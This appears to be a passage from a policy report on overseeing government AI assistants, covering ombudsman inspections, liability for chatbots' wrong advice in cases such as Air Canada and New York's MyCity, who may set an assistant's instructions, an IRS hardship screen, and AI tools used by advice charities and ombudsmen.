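| Private interview | Ask people, away from staff, what the assistant told them |
| Protected letter | A free channel to the overseer that neither the institution nor the supplier can read |
| Inspection without a complaint | Regular tests on how to complain, see a doctor or appeal |
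| Ban on reprisals | A ban on using these conversations in discipline, parole or immigration cases |

Inspectors should run the tests on the devices detained people use, because a prison's filters might block pages that the assistant can use elsewhere. Suppose the assistant normally gives the ombudsman's telephone number to anyone who asks how to complain about an officer, but leaves it out on six of 20 prison tablets. A test run from the ombudsman's office would miss the fault.

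Such a test could also get the tablet's owner into trouble if staff thought he had typed the question. The inspector should ask his permission, test many tablets, and tell the prison afterwards which conversations were tests. Marking the tests in advance would let the operator give inspectors better answers than prisoners get. The inspector should also report faults the same day. The New Zealand Ombudsman inspected Waikeria Prison in 2024 but did not publish the report until August 2026, by which time some of the cells had closed, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Two prison inspection reports published*.

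A channel to the overseer needs encryption, but staff might still see who opened it. If the ombudsman regularly sent everyone a message through the channel, opening it would no longer mark someone as a complainant. People could also use it to forward a bad answer from the AI, which would preserve a copy outside the institution. The choice to report would be theirs, as it is in the Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program.

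The channel would need enough people to read what it receives. Common Dreams reported that the US detention ombudsman's online complaints portal was offline by May 2026. The channel also would not help a resident whose dementia prevents her from using a tablet, so an inspector would still have to visit her.

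## Why advice from a chatbot is harder to oversee than a decision

A detainee who forwards a bad answer to an overseer has a copy of it, which most users of a government assistant lack. Ombudsmen usually work from documents. When a benefits agency refuses a claim, it sends a dated letter and keeps a file, and an official is responsible for the decision. The assistant that put the widow off claiming Pension Credit made no such decision. The table compares the two situations for an ombudsman who receives a complaint.

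| What the ombudsman looks for | Refused claim | Answer from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An act to complain about | The refusal | Perhaps none, if the user simply gives up |
| The exact words | Letter and file | Lost, unless the user or the operator saved them |
| The same result again | Same facts should give the same result | A second attempt or new wording may give another answer |
| Somebody to explain it | The official who decided | Several people: those who wrote the instructions, chose the sources or bought the model |
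| The rule broken | The law on entitlement | Unclear, if every sentence was true |
| The loss | The benefit refused | Whatever the user would have claimed after a better answer |

Omissions are especially difficult to assess, because the ombudsman must decide what the widow would have done with a complete answer. The British government relied on a similar uncertainty when it refused compensation over the state pension age. Many legal duties also depend on a decision being made, and the EU AI Act's strictest rules probably do not cover an assistant that only explains the law.

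### Simple answers to complicated law

The American law professors Blank and Osofsky examined automated guidance at every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023. Their *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) concentrates on two tools: Emma, which answers questions about immigration, and the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. The tax tool asks a series of questions with fixed answers and then states a conclusion, such as that an expense is deductible.

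Blank and Osofsky say such tools create "simplexity," which *Simplexity* (2025) defines as the government explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out how complicated it is or changing it to make it simpler. For example, the tax tool may ask whether an expense was necessary for the user's business and accept only yes or no, even where the law is ambiguous or courts disagree. *Automating Federal Agencies*, also by Blank and Osofsky, reports that the tool allowed some deductions that the law does not, and denied others that the law allows. A taxpayer who follows an answer that is too generous may owe the unpaid tax and a penalty.

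Interviews with officials help explain the errors. Agency lawyers often did not know exactly how the tools produced their guidance, and did not always help write or check it. The staff in charge mostly had technical or management backgrounds and tended to think the answers were not "law". Agencies relied on satisfaction surveys instead of testing accuracy.

None of these tools generated its own answers. Zelenak's *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* (2025) put the chances of a federal agency offering the public a generative chatbot at "practically nil", because one absurd answer could humiliate the agency. America.gov opened the following year. A generative assistant has no fixed menu, but its operator still wants short, clear answers, so the pressure to simplify remains.

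Part of this research was for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) sets out 20 non-binding points. Users should be able to reach a person, report errors and get a written record of the conversation with the date and time. Agencies should correct errors promptly and keep a public archive that explains each update. They should also publish all programmed questions and answers, which is impossible for an assistant that writes new answers.

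ACUS was more cautious about who should bear the loss from a wrong answer. It asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance on an answer should protect someone from a penalty, and to announce their position prominently. Blank and Osofsky have since gone further, arguing that people deserve some legal protection when an automated system misleads them. At a launch event for their book in November 2025, Osofsky said that the systems "get the answers wrong a fair number of times", according to TaxProf Blog's *Osofsky Presents “Automated Agencies,” Co-Authored with Blank, at UNC Law Book Launch* (2025). Blank and Osofsky want agencies to record the guidance they give, test its accuracy, and show the date each rule takes effect.

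### Who pays for a wrong answer

Such a date might have saved Charles Richmond $3,993. Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986, when he had the chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist described a rule that Congress had changed in 1982 and gave him an official form that was also out of date. The old rule would have ended his pension only if he exceeded the limit two years in a row, but the new rule required only one year, and he lost six months of payments.

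In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay Richmond. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised pensions for people who earned too much. If bad advice could bind the Treasury, officials who disliked a restriction could defeat it by telling people it did not apply. The majority also feared that liability would lead agencies to give "less advice", which would hurt poorer people most because they cannot pay for private advice. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a red herring, since Congress had already set aside money for these pensions. Two justices dissented.

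These arguments carry different weight when the adviser is an AI assistant. The Court thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees, but an agency can correct an assistant's answer for everybody at once. On the other hand, if an assistant had misled 2,000 people as the specialist misled Richmond, and each had lost the same amount, the bill would have been about $8 million. An official who wanted to bypass Congress would also need to change only one set of instructions.

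Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page saying they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

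Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had saved a screenshot, and the airline had admitted the chatbot's words were misleading.

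Air Canada was free to give Moffatt the discount, but paying Richmond would have violated a statute. The widow's case falls between the two. The law entitled her to Pension Credit all along, and she lost the money only because she did not claim it.

### Backdating a claim after bad advice

Congress has addressed almost the same problem with wrong advice from government employees. Since 1989, the US Social Security Administration has been able to treat people as having applied for certain benefits on the day its misinformation deterred them from applying. The agency's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of a 60-year-old widow whom an employee tells that she must wait until she is 62. When she applies at 62, the agency can backdate her claim by two years.

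The Social Security Administration also treats an incomplete answer as misinformation. In an example from its staff manual (*Misinformation*, 2023), a caller who supports a disabled daughter learns that his own income is too high for a payment. Nobody mentions that the daughter might qualify, so he does not apply for her.

An AI assistant's answer would probably not qualify under Social Security's misinformation rule, which requires the misinformation to come from an employee. The agency's manual also excludes general information on its website and statements about Social Security from other agencies, except those by State Department staff. This seems to rule out America.gov, which another agency runs. Even if Congress extended the rule to chatbots, the answer would have to be incorrect, misleading or incomplete given the facts that the adviser knew or should have known, and an assistant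 that tells users not to share personal details will have very few of those facts.

Claimants would also have trouble proving what a chatbot told them. The Social Security Administration prefers written evidence, such as its own record of a call, and will not accept a claimant's word alone. America.gov says it saves no conversations.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists errors including claims that employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could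 turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether people could withhold rent if their landlord did not make repairs, it answered no. Reporters then entered the same words twice, and both answers were very different from the one he got. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time, but the reporters could not tell whether it was.

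Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online while staff tried to fix it. The city added a warning that users should always double-check the answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. Weeks earlier, the Canadian tribunal had rejected the idea that customers should have to double-check, though a prominent warning might have made Moffatt's reliance on Air Canada's chatbot less reasonable.

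Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel that March and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about losing the public's trust. A federal agency in Air Canada's position could probably cite *Richmond* to avoid liability, but that decision rests on a clause about the federal Treasury and does not settle what a city would owe.

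The city later improved some answers and seems to have restricted which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the journalists' work, and that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down, about 22 months after the first report. Zelenak expected fear of embarrassment to keep federal agencies away from generative chatbots, but New York kept its chatbot running despite public embarrassment until after the mayor changed.

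The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, examined the wider MyCity project, on which the city had spent $100 million. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the project and its contracts poorly. Better management might have prevented some of the chatbot's errors, but it would not have compensated anyone who acted on them.

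It is unclear how many business owners followed the chatbot's advice. Many of the people it could have harmed never used it. A waiter whose employer keeps his tips, or a family that a landlord turns away, has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved and no chat transcript to show an ombudsman.

### Callers who cannot reach an official

Automated systems can also stop people from getting a decision at all. Twenty-eight Belgian ombudsman services warned on 9 October 2026 that web forms and chatbots were shutting people out, and that many were giving up on their rights. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that the services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in the previous year, an increase of nearly 10,000. About 36,000 of these concerned public services.

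These totals cover complaints of every kind, so they do not measure the harm from automation. The telecoms ombudsman was talking about private companies when describing callers as "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop". But if a benefits agency's telephone line worked the same way, a caller might never get far enough for the agency to refuse a claim, and an ombudsman would have little to investigate except the delay.

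Since the start of 2026, Belgian federal departments have been legally required to offer contact by telephone, by post and at a counter. This helps with oversight as well as access, because an official who takes over from a chatbot can make a decision that the person can challenge. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators want companies' customers always to have a way to reach a human too. The Belgian federal ombudsman, David Baele, fears that budget cuts will reduce human contact.

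### Wrong advice before chatbots

Ombudsmen dealt with wrong advice, such as the pension leaflets in *Bradley*, long before chatbots existed. Officials also give advice by telephone, where the wording varies and there may be no notes. The Social Security manual allows for this by letting staff consider other evidence, such as a statement from a neighbour who came along to the office. Staff should decide in the claimant's favour unless there is reasonable doubt or clear evidence to the contrary.

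In some ways, an assistant is easier to investigate than a telephone adviser. Its operator can keep the full text of every conversation at little cost, and an ombudsman can ask it the same question 100 times. An ombudsman can therefore still use the traditional method, which is to find out what the person asked and was told, compare it with what a competent adviser would have said, and recommend putting the person in the position they would have been in with competent advice. This works only if someone has kept the evidence and the law allows the remedy.

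### Transcripts, versions and relief

An assistant should offer every user a transcript, because people like the widow do not know at the time that they will need one. The operator could add a digital signature, a code that reveals any later change to the text. The user could then prove what the assistant had told her even if the agency had kept no record. Some people will lose their copies, so the agency could also store each conversation for two years under a random number that it gives only to the user. Some privacy risk would remain, because people type names and medical details into their questions.

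Each transcript should also include a reference to the operator's log of changes. The ombudsman could then repeat the question on the same version of the assistant and see whether the error was a fluke or one that many other users would have received. This will be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available for as long as people can complain.

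Relief for people who relied on a wrong answer will often need legislation, because an ombudsman's recommendation cannot authorise a payment that a statute forbids. Lawmakers could extend the Social Security rule to official assistants. They could also presume that someone who asked about a benefit and qualified for it would have claimed it after a complete answer. Without that presumption, the widow would struggle to prove that she would have claimed, because she only dropped the matter. The presumption would be hard to abuse, because backdating would pay only people who had met the other conditions all along.

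Relief could be narrower when an answer was too generous. Suppose an IRS assistant wrongly tells a shopkeeper she can deduct an expense, so she underpays her tax by $500 and faces a 20% penalty. She would still owe the $500, as Congress intended, but the IRS would waive the $100 penalty.

Agencies might respond by making their assistants say less, as the Supreme Court feared, though New York seems to have restricted its chatbot because of bad publicity alone. Relief for a user should also not come at someone else's expense. A café owner who followed MyCity's advice and kept the staff's tips might reasonably escape a fine, but the staff should still get their tips back.

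## Who may set or change an assistant's instructions

Backdating a claim repairs some of the damage from an assistant's bad answer. A better instruction might have prevented that answer, but only those with authority to change the assistant can write one, and at present that is nearly always the agency or its suppliers.

### Five layers of control

An assistant's behaviour depends on five things, and different people control them.

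| Layer | Who controls it now | Power that would suit an independent office |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training and published rules | The company that develops the model | Consultation, mainly when the agency chooses a model |
| Instructions | The agency that runs the assistant | Drafting a few fixed points, and consultation on the rest |
| Documents the assistant consults | Departments write them, and the operator chooses which ones it can search | Emergency change to a faulty page |
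| Actions it may take | The agency | Veto over new actions that are hard to undo |
| Rule for passing a case to a person | The agency | Drafting |

Consultation requires the agency to show the office a change to the assistant's instructions and consider its comments. A veto lets the office block the change, and drafting power lets it write text that the agency must use. An emergency change takes effect at once and is debated later.

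A veto suits new actions because agencies add them rarely and mistakes can be expensive, for example if an assistant sets up monthly payments from the wrong bank account. It would work badly for instructions, which an operator may change several times a week, because it would delay corrections as well as mistakes. An emergency change suits documents because correcting one page fixes both the website and every assistant that searches it. Users also still get an answer, which they wouldn't during a suspension.

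Vetoes can also strain working relationships. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed German officials, who often described their dealings with the units that could block their projects as adversarial. Those who had worked in mixed teams, where the specialists helped run the project, reported fewer problems.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes a stricter check for algorithms used in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would be reasonable before an assistant launches or starts filing applications, but far too slow for a change of wording. Green also surveyed 41 policies and concludes that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's decisions, so the rule for passing cases to a person may achieve little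 if the employee simply reads the assistant's suggestion and agrees.

### What an agency may make an assistant do to its users

The agency writes the assistant's instructions within limits that the model's developer sets. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and was last revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, organisations that build on its models direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that these organisations and their users can change.

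In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found that the order of authority was essentially unchanged and that the "red lines" that apply to every use of the models were the same. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked an agency's instructions below OpenAI's own rules but above a user's requests. The red lines rule out manipulation and large-scale exclusion, among other things. An agency would probably cross them by telling its assistant to lie to people about their entitlements, but probably not by telling it to keep answers short and to discuss hardship relief only with people who ask.

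OpenAI gave organisations this latitude partly because it expected those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. A taxpayer cannot switch to another tax agency, so public law has to provide the protection that OpenAI expects from the market. OpenAI also commits to being open about the important rules behind its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other organisations to do the same but does not require it.

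Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It lets an organisation restrict what Claude helps with but not turn Claude against the users it serves. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere. This would protect someone who asked GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude, about a forbidden subject, but it would do less for the widow, who did not know there was more to ask. Neither company's rules cover America.gov, which uses other developers' models.

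If an office drafts an instruction for an agency's assistant, OpenAI's ranking would give it the same rank as the agency's own instructions. Under the 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank that it contradicts, so the agency could cancel the office's instruction by adding a contradictory one below it. The agency could also tell the assistant to answer in 50 words, which would not contradict the office's instruction but would leave little room for exceptions. The office would therefore need to see the full instructions in the order they appear. Even the agency may not see everything, because OpenAI can add messages that the organisations using its models may not know about.

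### The hardship screen that the IRS declined

The nearest precedent for an independent office configuring an agency's software is a rule for passing cases to a person. When people cannot pay their tax at once, the IRS often lets them pay in instalments. If the debt is small enough and they will clear it within a set period, the agreement can be "streamlined", meaning that the IRS does not check whether they can afford the payments. In the 2019 fiscal year, about 1.9 million of the 2.8 million agreements were streamlined. The law protects people who would not have enough left to live on after the payments, but generally only if they know to ask.

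The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Can Systemically Identify Taxpayers at Risk of Economic Hardship* (2020) describes an algorithm that the National Taxpayer Advocate's researchers designed to find such taxpayers from data the IRS already held. The algorithm takes a person's income to be the larger of the figure on their tax return and the total that employers, banks and others reported. It compares this with the IRS's allowances for basic living expenses, which depend on household size, age and location. It classes people as able to pay if their income exceeds the allowances, if the records show an asset such as a home, or if somebody else claims them as a dependant. It flags everyone else as at risk.

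Suppose a cleaner who lives alone earns $2,400 a month. In 2020 the allowance for one person's food, clothing and similar items was $715. If her allowances for housing, transport and health care came to another $1,750, her total would be $2,465 and the algorithm would flag her. The flag would prompt an IRS employee to ask about her finances before she agreed to payments, but it would not cancel her debt.

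The researchers could not test the algorithm on streamlined agreements, because the IRS had never checked whether the taxpayers in them could pay. They tested it on 242,085 other agreements from October 2016 to mid-2020, in which the IRS was supposed to have examined the taxpayer's finances and decided they could pay. The algorithm's result was the same in 82% of cases.

The 82% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the IRS had judged every person in the test able to pay, and a program that always answered "can pay" would have scored 100%. The algorithm flagged the other 18%, and the test does not measure how many people in real hardship it would miss. When the researchers counted only the minimum allowances that everyone receives, agreement rose to 96%, but only because the algorithm flagged fewer people.

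The results for people on low incomes are the most important and the hardest to interpret. Among those with incomes up to $25,000, the algorithm's results matched the IRS's only 14% of the time, compared with at least 95% for those above $50,000. The algorithm may have flagged too many poor people, for example because it could not detect cash earnings, or the IRS may have accepted payment agreements that people could not afford. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The office had found earlier that many agreements of this type had no financial information on file. In a 2018 sample of nearly 300 agreements that did have this information, the results matched about 95% of the time, and in the 14 cases where they differed, the IRS had already planned to stop collecting if the person defaulted.

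The IRS called the idea "interesting" but declined to adopt it. In a written response that the Taxpayer Advocate Service published, the IRS said its main concern was that more people would have to go through long interviews about their finances, which would leave staff less time for everyone else. It also asked how the algorithm performed on people the IRS had excused from paying, which was a fair request because only such a test could show how many cases of hardship the algorithm misses. The Advocate replied that people may not know about the alternatives to instalments, or may be afraid to ask. The Advocate's office lists the recommendation as closed and not adopted.

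If the algorithm flagged 36% of the 1.9 million streamlined agreements in 2019, and each interview took half an hour, the IRS would need about 200 full-time employees to conduct the interviews. Some of that time would replace time employees would otherwise spend on agreements that people later fail to keep.

The 36% comes from the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a collection of proposals for new laws. Her office estimates that this share of people with streamlined agreements from the IRS's automated collection system in 2024 had incomes no higher than their allowances. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Assessment and Collection Procedures* (2021) gave 39% for 2018. The IRS can introduce a screen itself but has declined, so she asks Congress to require one. A 2025 draft of the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act contained similar language. She also suggests a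 cheaper way to use the screen, by telling flagged people who apply online that they can ask for help. An AI assistant could do this without an interview.

The Advocate's office had more success with a simpler rule. An earlier study by the office showed that an automated programme was taking money from the Social Security payments of people who could not meet basic living costs. Tax Notes, a tax publication, says the IRS asked the office for a percentage of the federal poverty level that could stand in for its algorithm. They agreed on 250%, and the IRS excluded people with incomes below that level from the programme. The IRS may have accepted this rule more readily because it required no interviews.

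### Writing the rules and auditing them

The main objection to letting an overseer configure an assistant is that the overseer will later have to audit its own work. Suppose an ombudsman drafts the instruction on Pension Credit and a user complains about an answer that followed it exactly. To uphold the complaint, the ombudsman would have to admit that the instruction was bad. The US Inspector General Act avoids this problem by barring agency heads from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to an inspector general, but the bar does not apply to the National Taxpayer Advocate.

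The hardship study shows how the problem can arise even when people are careful. The Advocate's researchers both designed the algorithm and chose how to measure its success. They were open about its weaknesses, and added a table after IRS staff reviewed the study. But five years later the Advocate still cites the 82% as evidence that the algorithm can identify people at risk "with a high degree of accuracy". An outside auditor would probably have insisted on testing the algorithm on people who could not pay.

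One solution is for one office to draft the assistant's instructions and another to test the results. In the US tax system, the Advocate could draft them, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who has already audited both the IRS chatbot and the Advocate's office, could do the testing. Many countries could divide the work between an ombudsman and a public auditor. The auditor would not be defending its own text, though it might still hesitate to criticise a fellow watchdog, and users might not know which office to complain to.

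Another option is to let the overseer control the tests and leave the instructions to the agency. The overseer would choose the questions and the pass mark, and the agency would decide how to reach it. The agency would then remain responsible for its assistant, and the tests would still be useful after a change of model, when an old instruction may stop working. OpenAI has separated rules from tests in a similar way, although it controls both. In March 2026 it published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow the Spec fully, so an agency could write a good instruction and still get bad answers.

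Controlling the tests does not remove the conflict entirely. If an assistant fails a test whenever it leaves out hardship relief, the overseer has in effect instructed it to mention that relief. The overseer may also miss problems its questions don't cover. A second office could check the questions every year or two, which would take much less work than auditing the whole assistant.

Where a country has two suitable offices, it seems better for the advocate to write instructions only on the few points that matter most to users, and for the other office to run the tests. A country with only one suitable office should probably have it run the tests, since a government can more easily find other people to write instructions than another independent auditor.

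### Four instructions for a tax-debt assistant

Suppose the IRS runs an assistant for people who owe tax, and Congress lets the Advocate draft four of its instructions.

| Instruction | What the IRS might object to |
|---|---|
| When a user asks about paying a tax debt, say that the IRS can pause collection if paying would leave them unable to meet basic living costs. | Many people who do not qualify will ask for it. |
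| When you mention a decision that the user can appeal against, give the deadline and say when it starts. | A wrong date would do more harm than telling the user to check the letter. |
| If the guidance does not settle the question, or the answer depends on facts you do not have, say so and say what is missing. | The assistant may add a warning to every answer. |
| If the user describes hardship or a problem the IRS has not fixed, give the Taxpayer Advocate's telephone number. | Routine calls will overwhelm a small office. |

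The Advocate has a stake in the last instruction, because more calls could strengthen her case for a larger budget. The auditor should therefore check whether callers need her office's help.

Suppose the IRS wants to change the first instruction so that the assistant mentions hardship relief only to users who say they cannot pay. The IRS argues that the shorter answer is easier to understand and that staff are already struggling with requests for financial reviews. As the operator, it must provide evidence for both claims and put the proposed wording in writing.

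The Advocate objects that people often agree to payments they cannot afford without saying so. She can cite her office's 36% estimate and cases in which a user signed up for instalments and then fell behind on rent. She might offer a compromise, such as one sentence on hardship with a link to the details. If she could draft the instruction, and not just issue a directive, she could keep her version in place until the IRS produced good enough evidence to change it.

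The auditor can arrange a trial of the two wordings but should not choose between them. In the trial, 10,000 randomly chosen users would get the IRS's version and another 10,000 would get the Advocate's. Suppose 300 people in the first group ask for a financial review and 200 qualify for relief, while in the second group 1,000 ask and 480 qualify. The Advocate's version would have led to 700 more reviews and helped 280 more people. At half an hour per review, each additional person helped would take 75 minutes of staff time, which is not much to spend on protecting somebody's rent or food.

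If just 14 more people had qualified, each would have taken 25 hours, and the IRS would have had a much better case. The auditor would publish the figures either way. The Advocate could then keep, shorten or drop her instruction, but would have to explain her choice to Congress if it went against the evidence.

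## AI assistants that work for the citizen

A government assistant still belongs to the agency, even if an advocate drafts some of its instructions. People like the widow could also be protected by an assistant of their own, run by an ombudsman, an advice charity or a legal aid office. Many people already use a general chatbot for this kind of help. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 35% of UK adults said they had used an AI tool for help with a problem such as money, benefits or housing. AdviceUK is a network of independent advice charities, and half of the members that answered its own survey had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity.

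### From a client's story to a letter

Suppose the widow calls an advice charity that uses AI. At intake, an adviser finds out whether the charity can help her and collects the facts, including that she lives alone and receives a disability benefit. Software then searches a set of trusted pages for the rules that apply to her, and a language model uses them to draft an answer or a claim. The adviser checks the draft against what the widow said. If the benefits agency refuses the claim, the charity helps her appeal or refers her to a lawyer.

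Developers have built tools for each step. Students working with the Stanford Legal Design Lab made a prototype that handles intake for tenants facing eviction or unsafe housing. Nava, a US company, has a tool that fills in benefit applications from existing records for a caseworker to correct and approve, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). Many of these tools are at an early stage. Five student teams built prototypes with legal aid groups in the first half of 2026, and Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026) reported that none was ready for wide release by that summer.

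### Caddy and two American legal aid offices

Citizens Advice is a network of some 270 local charities in England and Wales that advised 2.8 million people in 2024. Its branches in Greater Manchester developed Caddy, an AI tool for advisers, and later worked on it with the British government's AI incubator. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use Caddy. An adviser types a client's question, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's knowledge base, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor edits, approves or rejects the draft. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client, who never uses Caddy directly.

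In a randomised trial, supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's draft answers without changes, and advisers had a checked answer in about four minutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*. Advisers with access to the tool were twice as likely to say they felt confident and, most encouragingly, 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. The 80% measures approval rather than accuracy, since a supervisor in a hurry might approve an answer that leaves out an exception.

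Supervisor approval is also the main source of delay. Citizens Advice has considered letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, and building a bank of checked answers that could eventually go straight to the public. The bank would save a lot of time, but staff would have to recheck its benefit answers every April.

Legal Aid of North Carolina has offered the public a chatbot, LIA, since 2024. Staff choose the documents that LIA draws on and keep them up to date. After Hurricane Helene hit the state in autumn 2024, they added disaster relief information within days, according to the organization's *LIA Overview* (2025). The organization let Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, and his students audit LIA's first six months and publish the results.

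Lone Star Legal Aid, in Texas, has been more cautious about offering chatbots to the public. The office reports in *From Pilot to Practice* (Ayala, 2026) that its staff began using two internal chatbots in spring 2026, one for legal research and one for office procedures. A third, NAVI, will explain the law in plain language and direct people to services in their county, but in September it was not yet ready for release.

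### What the trials measured

*Generative AI and Legal Aid*, by Chien and Kim, reports the first field study of legal aid lawyers using generative AI, which is now mainly of historical interest. The study gave 91 people access to paid tools for one or two months, and 90% of them reported higher productivity, according to the abstract. Everyone got the tools, and only extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, was assigned at random, so the study could test the value of the support but not of the AI. People also often overestimate their own productivity.

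*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied how many of the suggestions were correct. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got 76% right, but the suggestions saved no time.

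The caseworkers could not judge how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, as the table shows for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw one. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | How often the chatbot must be right to help |
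|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Only four of the questions were easy, so the 81% is a rough estimate. But it suggests that advisers should use such a tool mainly for questions they find hard, and be slow to change their answers to familiar ones when the tool disagrees.

The results also weaken the case for always having a person between the chatbot and the client. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot would have scored at least 96% by copying its answers. But the test offered four possible answers to each question, which real clients do not. When the researchers put 89 of the questions to Nava's own chatbot without the options, it got 76% right. Clients also may not know which facts to mention.

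Nava also gave the chatbot to 61 caseworkers for 14 weeks, and everyday use was lighter than the experiment might suggest. About 65% of the caseworkers used it, and they asked an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, according to Chen, Esposito and colleagues in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. Use declined over time.

Drafting may be an easier task. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, used AI to write the letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. Advisers could send over 45% of more than 500 letters unchanged, and another 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing, according to the trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*. The advice was already in a call transcript, so advisers could check each letter against it.

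### How ombudsmen use AI

Two ombudsmen have published statements about their own use of AI. Both reserve decisions for people, but they allow AI for different tasks. The European Ombudsman lets staff use it to improve the style of letters and decisions, research the law and summarise large documents, but not to prioritise complaints or assess whether they are admissible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI to summarise complaints so that staff can pick out urgent ones and send each complaint to the right team, but staff may not use it to write anything that leaves the office.

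The Australian rule protects complainants from receiving machine-written text, but the European rule probably guards against the greater danger. A poor summary may leave an urgent complaint waiting for weeks, whereas an investigator can reread a clumsy letter before sending it.

The Australian office has moved quickly. Its first statement, in February 2025, listed only security monitoring and some completed pilots, including one that tested complaint summaries. By April 2026 the office was using the summaries regularly.

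The European Ombudsman's pilot uses GPT@EC, which belongs to the European Commission. An agreement bars Commission staff from seeing the Ombudsman's drafts and case material without permission. The safeguard is sensible, but the office still depends on a body it investigates to run the system and honour the agreement.

### Whether an ombudsman can argue one side

Neither statement mentions an assistant for complainants. An ombudsman could offer one to help people set out their complaints, and the New South Wales office has already tested this kind of tool. Such an assistant could ask the widow what happened and list the documents to send.

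An ombudsman's AI assistant would become a citizen's advocate if it chose the more favourable of two readings of a rule, or advised her to play down a weak point. The ombudsman would then have to judge an argument that the office's own software had written, and the benefits agency could reasonably object. Putting the assistant in a separate team would reduce the problem, but the agency would still see the same office arguing the case and judging it.

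Treating both sides alike can favour the agency, which has lawyers when the complainant does not. But an ombudsman investigates the facts herself instead of just choosing between two arguments, so a complainant needs an advocate less than she would in court. When she does need one, other bodies are better placed to represent her.

| Who runs the assistant | Can it argue for the user? | Access to the agency's files | Main difficulty |
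|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | No, but it can help state a complaint | Yes, when investigating | Judging its own tool's arguments |
| Embedded advocate | Yes | Usually | The agency may control the software |
| Legal aid office | Yes | Only what the client can obtain | Too few lawyers to check the work |
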